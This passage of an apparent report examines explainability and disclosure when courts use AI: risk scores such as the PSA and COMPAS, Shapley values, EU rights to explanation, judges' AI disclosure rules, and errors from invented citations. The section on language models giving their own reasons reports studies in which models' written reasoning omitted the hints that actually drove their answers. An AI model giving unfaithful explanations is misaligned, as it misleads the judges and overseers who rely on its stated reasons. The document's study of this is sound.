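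A defence lawyer can check a person's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores by hand in a few minutes. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires every assessment report to show the person's result on all nine factors and the three scores, so the defence has the information it needs. It also forbids the staff who prepare reports from calculating the scores by hand, to prevent errors, but that rule doesn't stop a lawyer from checking them.

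A defendant can see that a recent missed hearing counts double, but he would have to go back to the data behind the points to find out why. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights seem to come from a logistic regression, with each factor's effect on the odds rounded to a whole number. The points also don't show how likely a defendant with a score of 4 is to miss a hearing. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) examined arrests in one Illinois county from 2016 to 2020 and found weak evidence that equal steps in the score for missing court did not match equal rises in missed hearings. A judge who treats a 4 as twice as risky as a 2 is therefore guessing, which the court could prevent by printing the local rate of missed hearings next to each score.

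### Models that nobody can simply read

A rule list, like a points table, is a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has given the example of a list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can see at once which rule applied to him, and a lawyer can see that the first rule depends on sex and can object to it.

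These simple methods seem to lose little accuracy when used for risk scores, although there is no similarly simple alternative for reading a 55-page file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether more complex methods predict crime better than older ones. They suggest this is probably because a risk score uses only a few facts, such as age and criminal record, while complex models do best with rich material like images or text. A court that buys a risk score whose workings can't be read should therefore ask the supplier to show what the court gains from the added complexity.

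If a model is too complex to read, its developers can try to estimate afterwards which inputs mattered. One well-known method, LIME, creates many slightly altered versions of a case and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results. The weights describe this sum accurately, but the sum only approximates the model for cases similar to the original. If the approximation is poor, the explanation will be poor too, and the person reading it can't tell.

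Another method, Shapley values, adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the result. The shoplifter's score has three factors, so there are six orders, few enough to work through by hand. The pending charge raises his score for missing court by one level in four of the orders and by nothing in the other two, so its share is 4/6, or about 0.67 of a level. The conviction has the same share, and the missed hearing has 1.67. The three shares add up to three levels, the difference between the lowest score of 1 and his score of 4.

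A chart of these values would therefore show that the pending charge contributed two-thirds of a level, although deleting it leaves the score at 4. Both results are correct, because Shapley values divide the whole score among the factors, while deleting the charge shows the effect of changing one fact. A defendant who saw only the chart might spend his hearing arguing about a charge whose removal would not change his score.

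A counterfactual explains what would have changed the result. It suits a party who disputes a fact, and anyone who can run the program can produce one without examining its inner workings. A result usually has many counterfactuals. The shoplifter's score, for example, would also fall to 3 if both the pending charge and the conviction disappeared. Because a supplier could pick whichever counterfactual made its tool look most sensible, the party should be able to name the fact to test. Even then, a counterfactual shows only that a factor affected the result, and the judge still has to say whether it should have.

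### When a language model gives its own reasons

Asking a language model why it recommended £1,500 does not replace the work described above. The model will give a fluent answer, but that answer may not reflect what actually produced the recommendation. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it does, and quite a lot of stated reasoning is unfaithful.

Worledge and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and others, which found that early models' explanations could leave out what drove their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning at length before answering. They added hints about the answer to exam questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, mentioned the hint in its reasoning about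 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an explanation's apparent thoroughness is not evidence of its honesty.

In the fitter's case, the equivalent of a hint might be the sentence "the customer has a history of not paying" in his statement. The model could rely on that sentence and then write three careful paragraphs that discuss only the invoice.

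These experiments used exam questions rather than case files, and both models are well over a year old. Newer models may give explanations that include more of what influenced them. A court can test its own tool without seeing inside it by running the same file twice, changing a detail that should make no difference, such as the parties' names or the order of the documents. If the recommendation changes and the detail does not appear in the stated reasons, those reasons do not reliably explain the output. If nothing changes, the court has ruled out one hidden influence, but there may be others.

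Explanations affect the people who read them, whether or not they are faithful. Worledge and colleagues point to several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Written reasons make an answer look considered, and judging whether they are sound can take as much work as answering the original question. A tired reader will often trust an answer because it comes with an explanation.

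One of those experiments (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. More encouragingly, people relied less on the wrong answers when they also had sources to look at. Worledge and colleagues cite Fok and Weld (2024) for the same idea, that an explanation helps if it lets the reader verify the answer and does little good if it only hints at how the system reasoned.

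This is why the Los Angeles assistant shows quotations from the file. The trial there can't confirm that the quotations were what helped, because it compared students who had the whole assistant with students who had no assistant. A third group with recommendations but no quotations would have shown whether the quotations made the difference.

The stage at which a system finds its quotations also matters. Some systems write an answer and then look for passages to support it, as people do when they rationalise. Others choose citations as they write. Worledge and colleagues report that systems make fewer unsupported claims if they select the evidence first and write from it. A court can ask a supplier which method its product uses. But even an accurate quotation can't show why the model preferred one document to another.

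For a judge, a quotation is usually a better explanation than the model's stated reasoning. The judge can still use that reasoning as a list of arguments to consider, just as judges consider a lawyer's submissions without assuming they reveal what the lawyer privately thinks. But it doesn't belong in the court's account of how the model produced its output.

### *Loomis* and the secret weights

A defendant can make the shoplifter's calculation only if he knows the weights, and Eric Loomis didn't. In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked him to a car used in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, the commercial risk score, which rated him a high risk on all of its scales. The judge mentioned this,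 among other reasons, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected three objections to the use of COMPAS risk scores in sentencing. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't test the accuracy of a score whose weights the company kept as a trade secret. He also objected that COMPAS describes groups rather than individuals and uses sex as a factor. On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis had the scores and could check the questionnaire answers and public records used to produce them.

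The shoplifter's case shows the problem with that reasoning. He too could check the inputs, and he found a mistake. But without the weights, he couldn't have known that it didn't change one score and lowered another by two levels. A defendant in Loomis's position can prove that an entry is wrong without being able to show that it affected the result.

The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports must also include warnings about COMPAS, among them that its weights are secret and that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders as higher risk too often. These warnings may make judges more careful, but they give no guidance on how much to discount a particular score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote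 that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

Equivant, the maker of COMPAS, has a real interest in secrecy because a rival could copy a published formula at no cost, though there may be little to copy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Equivant provides only limited documentation, and that outside attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest something close to a weighted sum. If so, COMPAS was hard to explain because of a business decision rather than its mathematics. A reconstruction is only approximate, so Loomis couldn't have used one to learn how his own score was calculated.

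A court choosing a tool today can mostly avoid the dispute over disclosure by requiring in the contract that the supplier disclose the weights to the parties in each case. If a supplier refuses, the court can point to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool in use whose scoring is published.

### What EU law lets a party ask

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a different view of trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which it decided on 27 February 2025. According to heise online's *ECJ*, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because a credit agency's automated check had found her not creditworthy. She asked how the agency had reached that result.

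In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it. The credit agency must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

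That is close to a counterfactual, and the shoplifter's calculation would be a good model for one. "Without the pending charge, your score for a new arrest would be 2 instead of 4" is short and easy to understand, and it shows him what to dispute. It is doubtful that a bar chart of Shapley values or a model's own account of its reasoning would meet the same standard, since the CJEU asked for the principles *actually applied*.

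Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that a company that claims a trade secret must still give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This works well enough for a phone company, but if a court runs the tool, the same institution might both ask for secrecy and rule on the request, so a different court should decide.

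Few litigants will be able to rely on this judgment. It concerns decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Since SCHUFA, these include scores that someone else draws on strongly, but not decisions in which the judge has really weighed a tool's output. The judgment also wouldn't apply to the shoplifter, even if he lived in the EU, because criminal cases come under Directive 2016/680, whose right of access doesn't include a matching duty to explain the logic.

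Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of the cases that the GDPR leaves out. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't include the word "solely", so the right still applies when a judge is involved. The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

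A well-reasoned judgment may already explain the main elements of the decision well enough. An explanation of the system's role in the procedure would be new, and nothing in Article 6 of the Convention expressly requires one. It is less clear whether the court must also explain how the system works inside. The wording suggests not, though some scholars read it more broadly. The right to an explanation doesn't cover tools outside the high-risk category, such as a case-law search by topic, and EU or national law can restrict it. It also applies only where no other EU law already grants the same right.

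### From when does Article 86 apply?

The 2026 amendments make it hard to tell when Article 86 of the Act starts to apply. The delay to December 2027 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendments left on the general timetable. As worded, then, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave Austrian consumers before the change.

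However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule in Article 6 that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't start until December 2027. Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, but that is a weak argument for applying the right sooner, because the right covers only the high-risk systems on the list, and without Article 6 there is no way to tell which listed systems are exempt. A party who asks for an explanation today should expect the court to say that the right isn't usable yet.

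Tools already on the market may have even longer. The amending regulation keeps the 2030 deadline for older public-sector systems, and under its preamble, the date a model is first sold also applies to all later copies. If a supplier first sold a drafting tool in 2027, a court that bought an identical copy in 2029 would arguably not owe anyone an Article 86 explanation until August 2030.

A court gains little by relying on these arguments. It will have to keep the necessary records eventually, and telling a customer that her right to an explanation begins in three and a half years is unlikely to improve her opinion of the judgment.

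### Should the judgment itself describe the software?

A recent proposal from a European legal scholar would go beyond both laws by expanding the duty to give reasons. Judges who relied on AI would have to include both practical and technical explanations in their judgments. On the practical side, they would state which tool and version they used, at what stage and why, and what its known faults are. They would also explain how its output entered their reasoning, whether it changed their first view, and how they checked it. If they used a language model, they would also disclose their prompts and mark the passages that came from the model. On the technical side, they would explain how the tool works in general and, where necessary, why it produced this output.

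Requiring judges to write down how an AI system's output changed their decision would make them at least think about its influence. Parties would also learn about uses they could not have detected. Whether writing such a statement reduces automation bias is unknown, and a judge who has deferred to a recommendation without noticing will not report it.

The scholar who made the proposal raises serious objections to it and leaves open whether it is the right approach. One objection is the time it would take judges. In the earlier example of a file summary, the judge saved nine minutes even after checking and repairing the machine's version. Spending ten minutes on a statement would turn that saving into a loss. Judges would stop using the tool or, worse, keep using it without saying so.

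Most judges also can't explain how a language model works, and few people can in any useful sense. Judges would have to copy the supplier's description, and so would be vouching for something they don't understand in place of the company that built it. If a small claims judgment contains two pages on training data, the customer may never reach the paragraph about her £600. In Brazil and Mexico, where the law demands fuller reasons, inadequate reasoning has become a frequent ground of appeal, and a long technical passage would give losing parties more to challenge without improving the decision.

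Routine would also make these explanations less useful. After a few months, every judgment would contain the same sentences, such as "the court used AI tools responsibly and verified all outputs". A careless judge could write that as easily as a careful one, so it would not help readers tell them apart.

These objections are strong against the technical half but much weaker against the practical half. A tool works the same way from one case to the next, so the court can describe it once, in a public register, instead of each judge having to do so. Each version would have an entry setting out its purpose, permitted outputs, test results and known faults. People who understand the tool can write the entry, and the judgment can refer to it. Prompts and full outputs belong in the court's logs, and a party or an appeal court can ask for them if something looks wrong.

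Only the judge knows what the tool did in the case, what the judge read independently, and whether the output changed anything. The judge can explain this in three or four sentences. The explanation is unnecessary for a spelling checker or a program that assigns hearing rooms. A sensible threshold for including it is whether the output could have affected a finding or the result.

The last of those facts is hard to establish, because judges often can't know what they would have decided without the tool, and asking them to guess encourages a comfortable answer. A judge who wrote down a provisional view before opening the tool can easily answer by comparing that note with the judgment.

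### A paragraph for the fitter's case

Suppose the court allows a search tool that finds documents but makes no recommendation. The judge could write:

> I used the court's document search tool (register no. 7, version 2.1) to look for evidence of a cash payment. It found the bank record of the defendant's £600 withdrawal and the text message the claimant sent her that evening. I read both documents and the rest of the file myself. The tool did not suggest an outcome, and I wrote these reasons without it. I find that the defendant paid the £600, for the reasons in paragraphs 9 to 12. Either party may ask the court office for a copy of the search results.

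This is under a hundred words. It names the two documents because a party can check them, and it refers to the paragraphs that contain the judicial reasons instead of replacing those reasons. Its last sentence lets the fitter see whether the search found something in his favour that the judge left out. A court can keep the paragraph from becoming boilerplate by moving any sentence that would fit every other judgment equally well into the register.

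If the tool had recommended a figure, the paragraph would need to say so, and the middle sentences might read:

> The tool recommended judgment for £1,500. Before I saw this, I had noted a provisional figure of £900. I kept my figure because the recommendation gave no weight to the text message.

A judge who changed the figure after seeing the AI's recommendation should name the document that justified the change. If there is no such document, the judge changed the figure only because of the recommendation and still has time to reconsider.

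## Telling the parties, hearing challenges and correcting errors

The judge in the kitchen fitter's case could add a paragraph about the search tool to the judgment, but English judges generally don't have to. Rules on this differ, and some require judges to tell the parties whenever they use AI in a decision. Others require this only when the output affected the substance of the decision, and a third group lets judges say nothing, provided they adopt the text as their own.

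### Always telling the parties

Colombia has one of the most demanding rules, set out in Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). The mother of a boy with autism had asked the courts to make his health insurer waive its fees and pay for his transport to therapy. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld a ruling in the boy's favour and included answers from ChatGPT 3.5 in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court examined whether a judge or a chatbot had decided the case.

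The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because the judge had decided the case before using ChatGPT. The judge set out a position, the constitutional rules and a precedent with matching facts, and concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. The judge then asked ChatGPT questions and copied out the answers. The Court did change some of the orders about the boy's care.

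This reasoning seems to rely on the order of the paragraphs. A judge could question a chatbot before writing the judgment and still mention its answers last. Only a record of when the judge did each thing could rule that out.

The Constitutional Court also found that the judge had fallen short on transparency and responsibility. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), the council that administers Colombia's courts, explains why in its guide to the judgment. Copying out the questions and answers was only partial disclosure, and some of ChatGPT's information was inaccurate. A judge who uses AI in a decision must:

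- tell the parties;
- explain what qualifies the judge to use the tool, such as training;
- describe how the system works, including its limits;
- explain fully and clearly any reasoning that involves it;
- disclose the data used and where they enter the decision;
- justify why the tool was necessary and suitable.

Judges must also verify the AI's output and protect personal data, and they may not ask a general chatbot how to resolve a case. A decision made by AI without a judge's own assessment is invalid.

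The main argument for this rule is that people can't contest something they don't know about. The fifth duty helps most with that, because it directs the boy's mother to the sentence she might dispute. Reading about the judge's training helps her much less.

A duty to disclose every use of AI also needs a definition of AI. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, points out in a letter to the courts' administration (Neals (2025)) that ordinary legal research tools now contain AI that users can't avoid. Even the program his chambers uses to check citations contains it.

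### Telling them when it mattered

A South African case shows how useful a narrower disclosure can be. A bank wanted to repossess a man's Mercedes, and he argued that it had ignored his manual payments. Mawson (2026) reports in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* that the judge used ChatGPT to reconcile the man's records with the bank's ledger, found that the bank had counted the payments, and ordered him to return the car. The judge disclosed this use of ChatGPT in the judgment and reported checking the result. The man therefore knows which calculation to redo if he thinks it is wrong. South Africa's judiciary had not finalised its AI policy in October 2026, so the judge made the disclosure more out of a sense of duty than because of any national AI rule.

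The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a general rule of this kind. The weakness of narrower disclosure is that the judge decides which uses mattered.

### Saying nothing if the judge adopts the text

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges in England and Wales that they generally don't have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Similarly, judges don't tell the parties which clerk drafted a paragraph. They must still read the underlying documents, and they are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name.

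Canada's judges have similar freedom. *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (Vernier, 2026) reports that the Canadian Judicial Council's new guidelines of 20 October 2026 generally don't require judges to disclose their individual use of AI. The Council instead expects courts to be transparent about the systems they deploy. But it also lets judges use AI to look for inconsistencies in the evidence, which it classes as high-risk and allows only with independent verification. A litigant might therefore lose her case after software flagged a contradiction in her testimony, without ever learning that it had. She could still challenge the judge's reasons, but she wouldn't know to ask whether the software had compared her complete statements.

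Chubut, a province of Argentina, has gone furthest in protecting judges' silence about using AI, after a dispute over one conviction. In June 2025 a judge there sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. His lawyer appealed, mainly challenging the security camera footage and an expert's report on it. Above the passage of the judgment that rejected these objections, the appeal judges found a line offering "point IV" re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste. The trial judge had pasted in a chatbot's introductory line along with the passage it wrote, then signed the judgment.

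In Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the appeal judges annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial, although neither side had raised the use of AI. They couldn't trace the trial judge's reasoning because they didn't know which tool he had used or what he had asked it. They admitted that they would never have found out he had used AI without the stray line. La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reported that the judge would face an investigation.

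The line doesn't prove that the chatbot decided anything. "Re-edited" suggests that the chatbot had reworked an existing text, which may have been the judge's draft or the chatbot's own first attempt. The judge's prompts would probably have settled this, but the appeal judges didn't have them.

The prosecutors challenged the annulment, and the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it on 13 March 2026. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, the court held that appeal courts review the reasons a judge gives, and that judges need not record the tools they used because deliberation is secret. Chubut's rules on AI bind judges, but a breach voids a judgment only if it substantially harmed a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete prejudice. A new panel must hear the man's original objections, which the first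 panel never fully decided.

The highest court has a point, because a retrial achieves little if the reasons are sound. But its test is very hard to meet, because the man would need the prompts and the output to prove that the software harmed him, and the same decision lets the judge keep both private.

The best of the three rules seems to be that the court discloses only the uses of AI that could have affected a finding or the result, provided it also logs the other uses. The log protects a party when the judge misjudges which uses mattered. Relying on the judge's adoption of the text is risky because a signature shows who is responsible for the draft but doesn't show that anybody read it.

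### Who found the errors

Two American orders from the summer of 2025 illustrate that risk. In a securities case against CorMedix, a law school intern working for Judge Neals used ChatGPT for legal research. Neals had forbidden this, but only orally, and the intern told nobody. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several reviews, including a citation check. On 30 June, the court issued an early draft that had been through none of them. Defence lawyers wrote on 22 July to point out the errors, and Neals withdrew the opinion.

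In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) explains that a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to draft the order from public court documents, and that the court issued it on 20 July without the final review. According to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's lawyers pointed out that the order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the state law, made claims the record didn't support and referred to four people who don't appear in the case. Wingate replaced the order on 23 July. He described the mistakes as a failure to confirm information rather than errors in the core legal reasoning. The state appealed his orders blocking the law, according to News From The States.

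Both judges removed the faulty versions from public view so that nobody would cite them. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the committee, asked them to put the originals back to preserve the history of the cases. A court can meet both aims by leaving the old order in the public file with "withdrawn" printed across every page. The judges were also slow to explain the cause. Neals mentioned a draft issued by mistake in his final opinion, but not ChatGPT, and he didn't write his letter about the intern until October, after Grassley had asked.

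False authorities can also come from a party's lawyer. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted. The order relied on two cases that don't exist, and nobody at the trial court had looked them up before the judge signed. The wife pointed out the false cases on appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that AI had made up the cases but couldn't confirm it.

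A Quebec judgment may have the same defect. In a fraud case described by the Canadian legal magazine National in *Where’s the source for this?*, the Superior Court ordered the defendants to pay more than $120 million. They have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites invented decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. La Presse reported this in March 2026, and nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. If the allegation is right, again nobody checked the judgment by opening each cited case. The episode gave Quebec's courts a sense of urgency as they wrote guidelines for judges, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

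In these cases the opposing side or an appeal court raised the problem, not the court that issued the decision. That is worrying for small claims, where the parties often have no lawyer to look up a citation. A disclosure rule wouldn't have helped Neals, because he didn't know about the intern's research. Wingate's new procedure is more dependable. A second clerk must review every draft independently, and staff must print each cited case from a legal database and attach it to the draft. This catches invented cases, whether they came from an intern, a lawyer or a chatbot, because staff won't find them in the database. The second clerk still has to read each printout to check that the case supports the point.

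### US federal rules in late 2026

The Administrative Office of the US Courts, which supports the federal judiciary, issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025. As Neals quotes it, the guidance allows judges and their staff to use and experiment with AI tools while preserving the courts' integrity and independence. The office intended to replace it with a permanent policy, but it still appears to be the main national guidance on judges' own use of AI.

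Formal rulemaking has gone badly. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Critics worry that a rule would burden litigators, that rulemaking is too slow to keep up with the technology, and that AI is hard to define. The concern about litigators suggests that the project is aimed largely at what parties bring to court, so even a successful rule might have done little about drafting in judges' chambers. For now, a federal court that wants reliable checks should write its own.

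### When an error should undo the decision

A citation to an invented case doesn't always make the result wrong. Suppose the judge in the fitter's case cites one for the rule that traders must work with reasonable care and skill. Consumer law requires this anyway, so the court can correct the citation and leave the £900 unchanged. But if the invented case were the only reason for rejecting the customer's evidence of payment, the finding would have no support, and a judge would have to decide the point again.

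Quebec's Superior Court applied a similar test to an arbitrator in April 2026. Ziegler and Cyr (2026) explain in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* that the invented cases were central to his reasoning and that he had in effect delegated the writing of his reasons. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* notes that the use of AI was not itself the issue. According to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026), the parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Administrative Law Matters treats the case as improper delegation, since the parties had appointed this arbitrator and not ChatGPT. That objection would apply even if every citation had been real, but it is much harder to prove because delegation usually leaves traces only in the tool's records, while an invented case is visible in the text.

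### What a party needs, and what the court must log

| What the party needs | What it can reveal | What the court logs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | A fault the court already knows about | Name, version and settings at each use |
| Inputs | A missing document or a leading question | Documents supplied, instructions and times |
| Output | An invented case, or a finding nobody made | The full text with its sources |
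| The judge's changes | Errors the judge corrected or let through | Each saved draft and the final text |

The system should record all this automatically, because people who break the rules won't record it themselves. It should also record when the judge writes down any provisional view. In the Colombian case, such a record could have confirmed that the judge decided before consulting ChatGPT.

A court should keep its logs beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum, until the time for an appeal has passed and any appeal has ended. It should keep them longer for default judgments, because a defendant may not learn of one until someone tries to collect on it. Court logs would not cover an intern's private ChatGPT account, so courts still need to check citations.

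Confidentiality limits what the parties can see. Search results, translations and payment reconciliations come from material that both sides already have, so the court can hand them over on request, along with the tool's name and version. The judge's prompts and comparisons of drafts are more sensitive because they can reveal doubts that a judge is entitled to have in private. For example, a judge might ask the tool for reasons to believe the customer, then for reasons for the opposite result. If parties could routinely read such material, judges might stop testing their views or test them on their own phones instead.

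One solution is to keep the log of prompts and drafts sealed unless a party points to a concrete sign of trouble, such as an invented case, a stray chatbot phrase or a person unconnected to the dispute. A judge with no role in the case or its appeal would then read the log and answer a few fixed questions: whether the deciding judge asked the tool who should win, whether that judge had recorded a finding on the disputed point before requesting a draft, and which passages of the judgment match the output word for word. The parties would receive the answers and any extract they need for the appeal.

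Chubut's highest court would probably reject even a sealed log, because it held that nobody may review a judge's deliberation. The Colombian rule would allow more disclosure, since it requires judges to disclose without restriction the data they used. The sealed log is a compromise between the two. It gives the convicted man in Chubut a way to find out whether he has grounds for complaint, without publishing all of the judge's tentative thoughts.

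### Correcting many cases at once

Each of these failures concerned a single decision, but a fault in shared software can affect thousands. Suppose a court uses a program to calculate the balance owed in undefended debt claims. After an update on 1 March, the program ignores payments listed after the first page of an account statement. Staff discover this on 31 May, by which time it has processed 12,000 claims. The court could proceed as follows.

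1. **Suspend the program and preserve the evidence.** The court should save the faulty version, its settings and its logs before the supplier repairs anything. Otherwise nobody may be able to reproduce the fault.
2. **Trace the cases.** The logs show that 900 of the 12,000 claims included a statement longer than one page. Staff should also read a random 300 of the other 11,100, in case the fault is wider than it looks. Even if they find no errors there, up to about 1% of those claims, or roughly 110, could still be affected.
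3. **Pause enforcement in all 900.** The court should do this before reading the files. At 15 minutes each, the 900 files and the sample take 300 hours, and bailiffs could visit many people in that time.
4. **Notify both sides.** Suppose 240 of the balances turn out to be wrong. Each letter should give the old sum and the corrected one, explain the mistake in a sentence, and tell the reader how to object. The court should look for a newer address if earlier post came back.
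5. **Reopen without waiting for an application, where the law allows it.** If people applied for corrections as rarely as they respond to debt claims in Los Angeles (6%), about 14 of the 240 would get one. The claimant should have a chance to object before the court changes the sum, and no one should pay a fee.
6. **Repair the consequences.** The court should send the new order to bailiffs and credit registers, and order repayment if the defendant has paid too much. The old order should stay on file, marked as replaced.
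7. **Test before restarting.** The repaired program should process the 240 faulty files correctly, along with a fresh set of planted errors. The court should then publish what went wrong and how many people it affected.

Where national law doesn't let a court reopen a final judgment on its own initiative, the court can at least send each defendant a completed application form and extend the deadline.

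Errors in disputed cases take more work to correct. If a summarising tool has been omitting text messages, the log shows which judges opened a faulty summary, but not whether they also read the messages. Each judge should reread the file with the missing messages and record whether the messages could have changed a finding. Because judges may be reluctant to fault their own decisions, a second judge should check a sample of these conclusions. If the messages could have mattered, the parties should be able to address them before the court decides again, preferably with a different judge.

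## Partial and full automation compared

The faulty program that ignored payments did its harm in undefended debt claims. Courts have gone furthest with full automation in this kind of case, because a program that turns a creditor's unopposed form into an order does not have to resolve a dispute.

### Orders that no judge makes

Germany has processed payment orders automatically for decades. A creditor fills in a form with the names, addresses, sum and type of debt, and attaches no evidence. A program at one of the central payment-order courts checks that the form is complete and plausible. It also applies a few limits from the Code of Civil Procedure, such as one that excludes consumer loans with interest more than twelve percentage points above the official base rate. Court officers deal with the applications the program flags, but nobody has to read the rest before the court sends out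 the orders. Each order must carry a notice that the court has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money.

The debtor has two weeks to object, for free and without giving reasons. After an objection, either side can take the case to an ordinary court, where a judge considers it from the beginning. If the debtor doesn't object, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order and begin collecting, and the debtor has another two weeks to object to that order. A creditor can't use the procedure if the court could reach the debtor only by public notice.

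England has a criminal counterpart in section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022*, which provides for "automatic online conviction" for certain minor offences. An adult charged with a listed offence can plead guilty online and accept automatic conviction, and the system then enters the conviction and a fixed penalty without a magistrate. Ministers proposed to start with offences such as travelling without a ticket and fishing without a licence. For anyone who doesn't accept, the Act keeps the existing routes, including trial by a single magistrate on the papers.

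*The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought section 3 into force in November 2023. But the section only creates the power. Further regulations must set the fines, and both Houses of Parliament must approve those regulations, so the commencement date doesn't show that anyone has been convicted through the system.

Both procedures follow fixed rules, so people can work out in advance what the program will do, and both leave contested cases to a human court. In the German procedure, a debtor's silence counts as agreement, whereas an English conviction requires a deliberate act by the defendant. The stricter requirement for convictions seems right, because a court can order money to be repaid, but a conviction is also a public judgment about a person. Neither kind of agreement proves that the claim or charge is correct. A passenger whose phone died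 with a valid ticket on it may accept the fine just to end the matter, and a silent debtor may never have seen the letter.

The objection also has to be easy to make, as it is in Germany, where a debtor only has to say that they dispute the claim. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) suggests that AI could manage repetitive small claims through digital forms, with appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard. An ordinary appeal would be a poor safeguard here because the person appealing normally has to show that the first decision was wrong, so the defendant would be trying to overturn findings that no judge had made.

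Suppose a court issues 10,000 automated orders and 400 of them are wrong. If 30% of the people wrongly ordered to pay object, 280 wrong orders remain. If a clerk instead approves every order but catches only 10% of the errors, 360 remain, plus any correct orders the clerk wrongly changes. Full automation would then be more accurate. If only 6% object, which is the response rate for debt claims in Los Angeles, 376 wrong orders remain and the two systems are about equally accurate. To find out which case applies, a court has to audit orders that nobody opposed.

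### Estonia's robot judge and the AI arbitrator

In 2022 Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied that it had ever had a project to create a "robot judge", although articles and talks often describe Estonia as the country where a robot judges small claims. The claim goes back to a 2019 article in *Wired*, which reported that the ministry wanted a robot judge for disputes under €7,000. The ministry was looking for procedural steps to automate, including in payment orders for undisputed debts, which is much closer to the German procedure than to automated rulings on contested claims.

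The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The service handles construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone. The software summarises the claims, lets the parties correct the summary, assesses the merits and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and signs the award.

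Despite its name, the service is only partly automated, because an arbitrator reviews the outcome that the software recommends and writes up. That review matters more than a judge's would, because American courts set aside awards only on narrow grounds such as fraud or bias, and an ordinary mistake of law is rarely enough. Anyone assessing the service should therefore ask how often arbitrators change the result. The step in which parties correct the summary is worth copying in courts, since a party such as the kitchen fitter's customer would notice at once if a summary left out his text message.

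A default setting can turn partial automation into full automation without anyone deciding to. In the Los Angeles trial, Worledge and colleagues had the system mark a requirement as satisfied if a student hadn't finished with it after ten minutes. An experiment needs a rule like this, but in a live court the same default would let the system decide every point that a busy reviewer didn't reach, always in the creditor's favour.

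### Language models as judges

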